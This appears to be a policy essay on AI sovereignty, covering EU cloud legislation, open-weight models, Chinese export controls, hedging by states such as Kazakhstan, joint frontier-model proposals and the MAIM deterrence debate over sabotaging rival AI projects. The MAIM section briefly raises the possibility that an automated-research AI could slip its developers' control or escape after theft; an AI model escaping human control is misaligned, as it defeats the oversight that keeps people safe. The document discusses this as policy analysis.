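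On 11 November, two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes one of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warning about the technology that runs Europe's critical systems: "someone else can switch it off". The two members want accredited auditors to apply common EU standards, so that providers can't shop for a lenient national government. The full Parliament is due to vote in April 2027, and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

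### Sovereignty by download

Rohozinski, a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, suggests a cheaper route. American companies keep their best models on their own servers and rent out access, so an American president can change the terms for everyone. Chinese companies let others download their models, adapt them to local languages and run them domestically. He calls this "soft power as a download" and thinks that smaller, adequate models under national control may outlast better ones that come with conditions. He also argues that each new American export control makes the Chinese models more attractive.

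Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reaches a similar conclusion from the position of the American government, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. He argues that a government that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the vendor's usage policy or financial survival. He also makes the much bolder claim that training large models no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. The case for downloading models doesn't depend on this claim, because a hospital, for example, can value a model that nobody can withdraw even if better ones exist elsewhere.

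Some countries want to build models as well as download them. Switzerland trained Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, on its national supercomputer. Companies in Vietnam are building their own language models, cloud infrastructure and training data. In *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, Gardels cites the writer Dang Nguyen, who calls this a "third stack" meant to let the Vietnamese choose the data, models and rules while still trading with everyone.

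Rohozinski's evidence that countries are already leaving American systems is weaker than his argument. He relies heavily on the spread of cryptocurrencies, especially stablecoins, in Asia and Africa. But most stablecoins track the dollar, so their popularity is better evidence that people want to get around banks and sanctions than that they want to leave the American system.

### What a downloaded model secures

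A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working whatever its developer or the developer's government decides. The user can also keep sensitive data on its own machines and retrain the model for its own purposes. But open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, or with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

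The copy also needs chips to run on. At one byte per parameter, Apertus takes up 70 gigabytes and a model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000. If an AI chip holds 200 gigabytes, Apertus fits on one chip, but the larger model needs at least ten. The larger model also needs more memory to do any work, and many more copies to serve a whole civil service. A small country could stockpile enough chips for Apertus but would struggle to do so for the larger model.

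Even a model's developer can lack enough chips to run it well. Within days of releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI acknowledged users' complaints that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* links the chip shortage to Chinese companies' enthusiasm for releasing models openly, since American hosting companies with better access to Nvidia's chips could then run them. The sovereignty that a Chinese model offers a third country may therefore depend on American-designed hardware.

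Skills are harder to acquire than open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes critics who think talk of AI sovereignty confuses control over artifacts with capability. Rohozinski's own example of local adaptation illustrates their point. Researchers further trained Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on 20 African languages. A Nigerian computer scientist leads the group, but it works in Montreal.

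Finally, a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. Its owner can retrain it, but to get a next-generation model, the owner has to train one from scratch or wait for somebody else to release one. Open weights therefore protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, but much less well against a supplier that stops releasing new models.

### Open weights as statecraft

This last possibility became more realistic in 2026. Yoon had already suggested in March 2025, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, that open release helped Chinese companies get round American sanctions and recruit the world's developers to improve their products, but that a government so concerned with control might come to regret it. By July 2026 Chinese officials, fearing that adversaries could turn the technology against China, were discussing limits with the leading developers, according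 to Huang and Li in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*.

In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, which include two trillion parameters and a ranking among the world's ten best. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

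Under the draft, Shivam reports, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence. Chinese companies could also get automatic licences to run the restricted models on infrastructure they own abroad. The draft therefore restricts least the kinds of access that China could later withdraw, and is stricter about copies that it could not recall. If officials applied it strictly, the Chinese offer would be more like the American one.

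Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could stop the flow of models, not as a decision to do so. That possibility already gives a country planning its public services around the next Chinese release a reason to have another supplier.

### Measuring sovereignty

If sovereignty comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, summarises the most systematic attempt so far, which he and Joshua Brause made for Augur, a group that studies the AI supply chain. They profile 12 countries and blocs across six segments: energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. For each they assess autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, and resilience, meaning the ability to keep those capabilities going through shocks. The results fall into four groups:

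- fully sovereign: the United States and China
- partially sovereign: South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- beginning to reduce dependence: the European Union and the United Kingdom
- largely dependent: Israel, Singapore and Australia

Tanner and colleagues get a very different result for Europe. They count the layers of the stack in which each country is a leader, and place the EU beside the United States and China because its member states together lead in every layer except computing hardware. This method gives the EU credit for its research, rules and networks. Augur instead assesses whether a country could carry on after a shock, which depends more on computing hardware than on the other nine layers.

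Averages can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a country scores 90 out of 100 in five of Augur's segments and zero in chips. Its average of 75 makes it look fairly sovereign, yet a supplier could stop it from replacing its hardware. The UAE's place in Augur's second group may be misleading in this way, because its impressive data centres depend on American export licences. Calling the United States "fully sovereign" is also generous, because it relies on foreign chipmaking, and Mulani himself says that no nation can escape these interdependencies.

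CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers think in terms of "partial sovereignty", with control over some layers and dependence in others. Its five case studies include India, France and Singapore. India builds language models for its own languages but runs much of its AI on American clouds and chips. France supports Mistral and European data centres but buys from Nvidia. Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology and concentrates on controlling data, applications and rules. CSET's approach produces no ranking or single score, but a government using it has to state which layers it wants to control and why.

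### Is it worth the cost?

The most common objection is that building everything at home wastes money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings, agree and warn of duplicated and stranded public investment. Brookings' donors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which would lose sales if more countries built for themselves, though the authors say no donation influenced their findings. The BCG Henderson Institute adds that a country could spend heavily on today's kind of AI just before a different kind replaces it.

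Defenders of sovereignty can answer that a country doesn't need a full stack. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a minimal fallback, preferably with compute pooled by several countries, so that losing a foreign supplier would be bearable. An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes the calculation. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 100. A complete national stack costs 60 and would prevent 95 of the damage, while a fallback of small open models on domestic servers costs 8 and would prevent 60.

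The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above about 13 per cent (8 ÷ 60). Upgrading from the fallback to the full stack costs another 52 but prevents only another 35 in losses, so the upgrade would not be worth buying even if a cut-off were certain. The fallback also weakens the supplier's threat, because a cut-off would cause a loss of 40 instead of 100. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly argues that domestic capacity may deter others from cutting a country off.

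On these numbers, the objection defeats the case for several complete stacks but leaves a strong case for partial ones. Fewer countries would be self-sufficient than the slogan implies, but more could withstand a year of disruption.

Tanner and colleagues also worry that the term "sovereign AI" can make protectionism sound respectable. The EU package gives them less reason to worry than one might expect. Blancato notes that the Commission left out an explicit "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation, although France wanted a European preference. President Emmanuel Macron had complained that China buys only Chinese products, the United States prefers American ones, and only Europe favours foreign ones in practice. As proposed, the ownership rules would apply to about a tenth of public-sector data, and American companies could use the faster permits to build still more data centres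 in Europe.

techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* describes an amendment that would also require private companies in sectors such as energy and transport to assess their critical activities in a similar way. This would protect more of the activities that a cut-off could damage, but it would also close more of the market.

### Censorship and safety

A state that controls its own AI can control what the AI tells its citizens. Before a model is released, Chinese regulators check that it conforms to socialist values. In 2024, a Chinese video generator returned errors when users asked for the Tiananmen Square protests, according to The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology*. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, told Gardels that every culture will censor something: criticism of the Party in China, offensive speech about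 race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world.

Lee is right that no model is neutral, but a company's caution about offensive speech is different from a legal ban on criticising the government. Open weights are a better reply, because users abroad can test a model for political bias and retrain it, though they can't easily find out what the developer left out of the training data. This reply doesn't help people whose own government runs the sovereign model, because under the Chinese doctrine the right to choose belongs to states.

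The safety objection is harder to answer. A model that nobody can switch off remotely appeals to dependent governments, but also to terrorists and criminals. If researchers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer can't withdraw the copies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has praised open models for letting universities and smaller countries take part in AI development, but acknowledges that they invite misuse. He expects a balance between open and closed systems.

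China's Commerce Ministry now makes much the same objection, defending the draft export controls partly on the ground that malicious groups could use advanced models to attack critical infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina after Xi's speech, expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Outside scrutiny of open models helps to find faults, but it can't fix copies held by people who want to keep those faults. A workable compromise is probably to release models that pass demanding tests and hold back the most capable ones, which would leave countries that rely on downloaded models at least a step behind the frontier.

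### A new dependence

Schaefer also sees the popularity of China's open models as a chance to make the world depend on the Chinese stack, particularly while cheap American alternatives are scarce. Developers can adopt these models quickly. Huang and Li report that DeepSeek's share of AI usage on Vercel, an American platform for software developers, rose from 1 per cent in April 2026 to 23 per cent in June.

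Some Chinese companies market AI systems as sovereign even though the buyer still depends on Chinese technology. Zhipu AI, for example, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, which CSET describes as Chinese models together with hardware on the customer's premises. Mulani calls such arrangements "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty" and says that the United States offers them too. He wants Washington to make its version more attractive, and even to tie chip exports to membership of Pax Silica.

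Rohozinski would reply that a downloaded model is easier to leave than a rented one. This is true if the customer takes only the weights. A ministry that runs Qwen on ordinary servers can keep using it while it tests Apertus or an American open model, and switching mainly requires adapting the new model. If the ministry has also bought Chinese chips, cloud software and maintenance, it may have to replace all of them at once.

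## The case for hedging, and for a third bloc

Many governments can't afford a full AI stack and don't want to depend on one supplier. Some hedge by buying from both American and Chinese companies, joining both sides' organisations where they can, and avoiding commitments that would be hard to reverse. Others hope to pool resources with countries in the same position and form a third bloc. "We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

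### Swing states and brokers

In December 2023 Goldman Sachs applied the American election term "swing state" to AI, according to The Daily Upside's *AI Started a New Storm in Geopolitics*. It named eight "geopolitical swing states": the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India. Most of them have since leaned towards the United States by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, but South Korean companies still run chip factories in China.

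Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a theory of how technological swing states gain influence. These states have real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both powers, but they can't impose rules on everyone else. Their strength may lie in research, a place in the chip supply chain, infrastructure such as submarine cables, or a voice in standards bodies.

The influence comes from brokerage, which means connecting parties that can't easily deal with each other directly. Tran starts from the fact that even someone with all of a model's parameters can't reliably explain why it gave a particular answer. Regulators therefore look at how the developer tested and documented the model, and power shifts to whoever runs the tests and audits. The American and Chinese governments can't readily verify each other's claims about AI, and neither is likely to welcome the other's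 inspectors. A third country whose certificates both trusted could make an agreement possible and would have a say in its terms.

Tran describes three strategies, each with an example:

- **Delay and hedging.** South Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, the South Korean government negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time before they had to commit billions of dollars to new supply chains.
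- **Selective alignment.** Singapore works with different partners on different issues. It hosts American cloud companies' data centres, and since 2019 it has published a framework for AI governance that industry groups use as a template.
- **Normative intermediation.** India tries to change what negotiations are about. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion.

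These are examples of skilful diplomacy, but none involves a third country vouching for American AI to China, or for Chinese AI to the United States. South Korea probably got its waivers more because of its factories than because AI is opaque, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. The new American licence requirements of November 2026 applied to Singapore despite its reputation as a regulator. Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence. Such a position helps when both powers want a country's goodwill, but it also gives both of them something to withdraw.

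### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan balanced larger powers long before AI. Harvard's Belfer Center describes Kazakhstan's current policy as "double-hedging". Closer ties with China protect it against Russia, while ties with Turkey, the EU, the United States, the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea protect it against both China and Russia.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has made AI a national project. He wants it to improve the government and the wider economy, and to become an export industry in a country where oil makes up about half of exports, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. His government created an AI ministry in September 2025, and an AI law came into force in January 2026.

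In late June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. American officials valued Kazakhstan's critical minerals and its position on the trade route across the Caspian Sea. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* reports that Madiyev expected investment, technology transfer, and help developing chip and battery production in return. He said Kazakhstan wanted to be more than a supplier of raw materials, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры*.

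Three weeks later, on 16 July, Madiyev signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Tokayev had already backed the Chinese proposal on a visit to Beijing, as Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reported, so the signing was less sudden than it looked. Kazakhstan wanted a say in international AI standards. It offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), though the first summit went to Beijing.

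RUSI calls Kazakhstan the only Pax Silica signatory that also belongs to WAICO. The Astana Times lists Qatar among WAICO's founders, which would make Qatar a second, but later accounts name only Kazakhstan.

The United States is Kazakhstan's main source of AI chips. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia processors, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The $10 billion "data center valley" is under construction at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Firebird, an American developer, is a partner in the project, along with the state-owned Kazakhtelecom. Madiyev says the valley will run 100,000 processors, and he plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. The two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are adapted from open-weight models made by the American company Meta.

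Chinese companies are stronger in networks and equipment. CAPS Unlock (2026) reports that Kazakhtelecom has also signed memoranda with Huawei and China Telecom, and China has a significant share of Kazakhstan's market for consumer and business electronics. ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia* concludes that balanced diplomacy has not yet produced a balanced set of suppliers, because China still dominates the region's digital infrastructure.

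Signing with both sides therefore protects Kazakhstan less than it might seem to. A second supplier protects a country if it can replace the first, but Kazakhstan's two suppliers mostly provide different things. Huawei's network equipment could not train the next Kazakh model if the United States stopped licensing chips, and Nvidia's processors could not keep the networks running if Chinese companies stopped maintaining them. Kazakhstan gets investment from both sides, but for now it depends on both and cannot replace either. It may also have to give one of them up, since American officials have drafted a letter telling members of both bodies to choose, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*.

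### Agency as a test

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli 2026, Carnegie Endowment) proposes a test that fits hedging countries better than ownership does. The test is whether a state can switch providers, impose conditions on them, adapt the technology to its own needs and take part in making the rules, an ability Belli calls agency. A country could own very little of its stack and still have a good deal of agency if it could change suppliers quickly.

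Kazakhstan does fairly well on this test for models and badly for chips. Its researchers have already adapted Meta's models and could probably adapt Alibaba's Qwen too. The country can set conditions for data centres on its territory because developers want its electricity. But the American government sets conditions for the chips inside them, and no alternative supplier could easily fill an order for 100,000 advanced processors.

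In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, Ito (2026) argues that countries should use several models and learn to evaluate them independently. Cutting off any one model would then achieve little, so rivals would have less reason to try. Ito is the chairman of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that stands to gain if customers don't settle on one American provider. His argument holds only if no single government can cut off all the models a country uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject to American export law, and a single order could cover all three. A ministry that can switch among them is protected if one fails or raises its prices, but to be protected against the American government it needs a model from another jurisdiction or one running on its own servers.

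Belli also wants governments to require common standards and portable data, so that customers can switch providers without rebuilding their applications. He recommends joint procurement and shared computing centres for most states, but concedes that unequal partners with different interests will find such cooperation hard to sustain.

### A joint frontier model

Abecassis and colleagues have the most ambitious plan for cooperation. In a blueprint that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, they propose that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

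The economic argument is that countries can split the cost of training a model. That cost is fixed however many countries use the result, so ten equal partners would pay a tenth each. Running the model costs more as more people use it, but each country can pay for its own use. The table shows the paper's projection of how the fixed costs will grow.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
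| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten partners could buy the 2028 cluster for about $2.1 billion each, which is affordable for a rich country. The actual cost could be much higher, though, because the estimates assume that past growth rates continue and leave out salaries, and a leading company may need several training runs a year. The paper cites Anthropic's chief executive, who expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the paper's own figure. The whole 2028 cluster would cost only about 3 per cent of what the five largest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Even though much of that American money pays for serving customers, the partnership would have to be unusually efficient to keep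 up.

Most of the work would take place in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, so that enough good researchers would work side by side. Members would contribute money, compute, data or people. The EU could supply much of the early compute from supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, which has 24,000 processors, and from five planned gigafactories with at least 100,000 processors each. The proposal's 2027 date for the gigafactories now looks optimistic, since they were still at the stage of inviting expressions of interest in early 2026, according to the Portulans Institute.

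Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could count on less talent than this suggests, because the figure includes people who left those countries for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. Citations also reflect the influence of a researcher's papers more than experience of training very large models.

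The partners would have a material reason to stay, because a country that left could lose its right to the next model. Licences and access could depend on what each member contributes, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Managers would run the project day to day under the governments' oversight, so that the governments would not have to negotiate every decision. Unlike Belfield's allied project, this one would have no American government to overrule the others. But the countries that hosted the core facilities could still seize them in a crisis, so the choice of sites would matter as much as the voting rules.

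The plan's biggest weakness is its dependence on others for chips. It acknowledges that it relies on continued access to advanced processors, which in practice means American ones. Without American licences, the partners could not build the next cluster, so the third bloc would at first be sovereign in models but permissioned in chips.

The authors reply that even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would leave its members with better researchers, data and computing centres. But they concede that only a competitive frontier model would free them from choosing between dependency and weakness.

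### Coordinated specialisation

García-Herrero and Dutta, writing for the Portulans Institute, propose a more modest goal for their shared fallback. They compare it to a spare wheel, which gets a driver to the next exit but is no substitute for a new car. A coalition would run its essential services on pooled compute while it negotiated with the supplier or found a new one.

They rate seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven tools of governance. The EU leads on five of the seven tools but only one layer, the equipment for making chips. Taiwan is the reverse, with a lead in manufacturing chips and minimal strength in every tool of governance. Under "coordinated specialisation", each member would therefore concentrate on what it already does well:

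- the European Union on regulation and chipmaking equipment
- Taiwan on manufacturing chips
- South Korea on memory chips and, increasingly, compute
- Japan on rules for moving data across borders
- India on public digital services, and on a compute programme that had 34,000 processors and aimed for 100,000 by the end of 2026

Sovereign capital could provide patient finance. The EU has already set aside €20 billion to help finance one component, its gigafactories. The model for the whole project is Airbus, for which Britain built wings, Germany fuselage sections and Spain tails. However, Airbus succeeded in a field with many failures.

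Airbus also had an advantage over a compute pool, because a country that withheld wings would have stopped production of an aircraft it hoped to profit from. A country that withholds its processors from the pool can still use them itself. García-Herrero and Dutta recognise that a member with a secure fallback of its own could stop sharing while still benefiting from the coalition's market power. They propose that members agree on audits, data, intellectual property and disputes before building anything, and publish common measures of dependence. They don't claim that this would be enough, and they leave open whether the coalition would be stable.

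The proposed members also have commitments elsewhere. All except Taiwan have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. TSMC makes chips for American designers, so Taiwan would risk a great deal by helping to build a rival to them. These countries could probably agree on a backup, which the United States might tolerate as insurance among friendly countries. They would find it much harder to stay united if the United States opposed them.

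### The permanent periphery

A weaker AI model is useful as a backup only if it is good enough, and Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, doubts that it will be. He assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and transform the economy. Countries without frontier models would then keep growing, and might be comfortable by today's standards, but they would lose wealth and influence relative to countries that had them.

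Leicht argues that in some activities no fixed level of quality is good enough. A bank's defences have to stop the best AI that attackers can use, and a trading firm has to beat the best AI its competitors use. Even a short delay in access could therefore harm either one. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, the initial list included no foreign firms or governments, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht expects more such delays, because American companies want to prevent distillation (training a rival model on their models' outputs), stop misuse and ration scarce compute.

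He thinks that building a domestic alternative could make things worse. A government that wants its own AI champion first tells public bodies to buy from it, then restricts foreign competitors. Local companies have to use weaker AI and become less competitive, so they need protection too. The longer this continues, the more painful it is to reopen the market. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Ageing middle powers would be trying to catch up with an economy that was growing faster than their own.

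The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) gives reasons to expect the opposite in much of the world. It argues that reliable infrastructure, suitable applications and finance will matter more to buyers than having the most powerful model, and that cheaper Chinese systems may become the default. The two arguments largely concern different uses. A health ministry can summarise patients' records with last year's model, but the agency that protects those records from hackers may need a newer one. Leicht's warning is therefore strongest for security and for industries that compete directly with users of better AI, and weaker for most public services, which are what the fallback is meant to keep running.

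Leicht proposes that middle powers offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. He believes the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose compute it had already paid for. But the American government could cut off the host country's users while the data centre went on serving everyone else. The guarantee would be credible only if the host could respond by shutting the site down and was willing to lose the investment. Leicht also advises countries to strengthen industries that frontier AI will still need, such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory chips, and German or Japanese manufacturing. An AI supplier could not replace these by moving its data centres.

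### When a fallback pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year to a country. If a supplier cuts it off, an unprepared country gets only 20 that year. Keeping a fallback ready would raise that to 70 and cost 5 a year. Building a full national stack instead would raise it to 85 but cost 40 a year. The table shows what is left after these costs.

| | Normal year | Cut-off year |
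|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 20 |
| Prepared fallback | 95 | 65 |
| Full national stack | 60 | 45 |

If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, doing nothing is worth 100 − 80*p* on average and the prepared fallback is worth 95 − 30*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 per cent, and above that the fallback is the better choice. The national stack is worth less than the fallback in both columns, so it is the worse choice even if a cut-off is certain. It could be the best choice only if the fallback were worth less than 50 before its cost. With a fallback worth 30, for example, the national stack would be best if the chance of a cut-off were above about 64 per cent.

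The example holds the value of frontier access constant, which Leicht disputes. If that value doubled to 200 while the fallback stayed at 70, preparing would still be worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off was above 10 per cent, because it would still save 50 if one happened. But the prepared country would lose 130 in a cut-off instead of 30, and would find it much harder to resist the supplier's demands.

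The example also assumes that a hedge doesn't change the chance of a cut-off. If the chance is 20 per cent without preparation, doing nothing is worth 84, and the fallback is better only if preparing it doesn't raise the chance above about 37 per cent. Storing open models on domestic servers is unlikely to provoke a supplier that much, but joining its rival's organisation or installing its rival's equipment might.

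Averages also don't show how bad the worst year could be. A government that feared for its hospitals might reasonably prepare even if the chance of a cut-off were only 2 per cent. Sharing a fallback would reduce the cost, but a supplier might well cut off several partners at once, and a pool with only enough servers for one member's emergency would then be too small.

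## The case for deterrence: would a bloc sabotage a rival's AI?

Stored models and spare servers protect a country if a supplier cuts it off, but not if a rival's AI becomes powerful enough to defeat its armed forces. Some strategists think a government that saw this coming would try to sabotage the rival's project first, and that fear of such an attack could deter every government from trying to build such an AI. If they are right, no bloc could safely use AI to dominate the others, and the balance between blocs would depend on the threat of sabotage.

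The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Every state would expect this response, which should deter it from making such a bid.

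### How MAIM would work

The argument starts from the dominance doctrine, the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no rival would trust the winner's assurances, such as an American promise to Russia to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They think a state would most likely gain such a lead by fully automating AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". A state that began one might also lose control of the result, which would worry its allies as much as its enemies.

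MAIM also assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier developers' data centers are so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana, for example, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block chip supply chains for months or years.

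Rivals would start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Beyond that, they could threaten assets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

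The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear superpower can attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. But MAD deters by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to reply with, while the United States and China both do. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

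Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Competitiveness can conflict with deterrence, because an American-led bloc that competed well would widen the lead that China fears. Both sides would need a way to tell ordinary competition from a bid for dominance.

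### Red lines and hidden projects

Hendrycks has suggested that states draw the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies will approach this line gradually. If AI did half of a company's research one year and 60 per cent the next, a rival would struggle to tell when the company had crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasting AI development with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable.

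A recursion could also end before a rival reacted. If the rival needed two months to notice the recursion and another month to act, it could interrupt one that took six months but not one that took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, the step from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. But nobody has observed that step, so a government that relied on these projections would be risking its security on untested estimates.

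An earlier line would leave more time but cover many more projects. A model that is better at writing software is probably also better at AI research, so banning models that are good at AI research would also restrict ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. MIRI would therefore draw the line at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

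Even a well-chosen red line is useless if rivals can't tell when it has been crossed, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not what its computers are working on. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training over many sites, or conceal it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can make a convincing threat, but under this plan it would see one only after the threat had secured inspections.

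Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair argument for being vague about the response, but it is less convincing as an argument for being vague about what counts as a violation. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a recursion had begun.

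### Would sabotage stop the project?

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI cites this as a reason to expect that sabotage would delay an AI project but not end it. Developers can restore a copy of a model saved before an attack, and their hardware may vary in type and location. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. A few games are weak evidence, but the result is plausible.

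Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, raised a more basic problem. They pointed out that a government that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its programme, because that state has to spend money on protection, may choose less alarming methods, and reveals something about its intentions if it refuses all inspections.

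To deter a project, sabotage must be likely enough to succeed that the project is no longer worth its cost. Suppose a project costs 20, has a 50 per cent chance of success without interference, and would bring a gain of 100. Sabotage would have to be more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. If the government also expects to lose 100 if it fails, because its rival will then win the race, success is worth 200 more than failure and the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

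A government is therefore much easier to deter if it believes its rival will stop too. The threat of sabotage alone probably wouldn't be enough, but Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural path towards this kind of cooperation, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections.

A rival might steal the model instead of destroying it. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal counted theft as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft might preserve the balance with less danger of war, but two governments would then have a system that might escape control.

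### When a bloc would attack

A bloc has a reason to attack when the loss it expects to avert is greater than the cost of the attack plus the expected cost of war:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C* + *w* × *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival's project would cause a loss of size *L*, and *s* is the chance that the attack works. *C* is the cost of the attack, *w* is the chance that it leads to war, and *W* is the cost of that war. The table uses made-up values: a 50 per cent chance of a loss of 100, an attack cost of 5 and a war cost of 400.

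| Chance of war | Chance that the attack works | Expected loss averted | Attack cost plus expected war cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 50 | 45 | Attack |
| 15% | 100% | 50 | 65 | Hold back |
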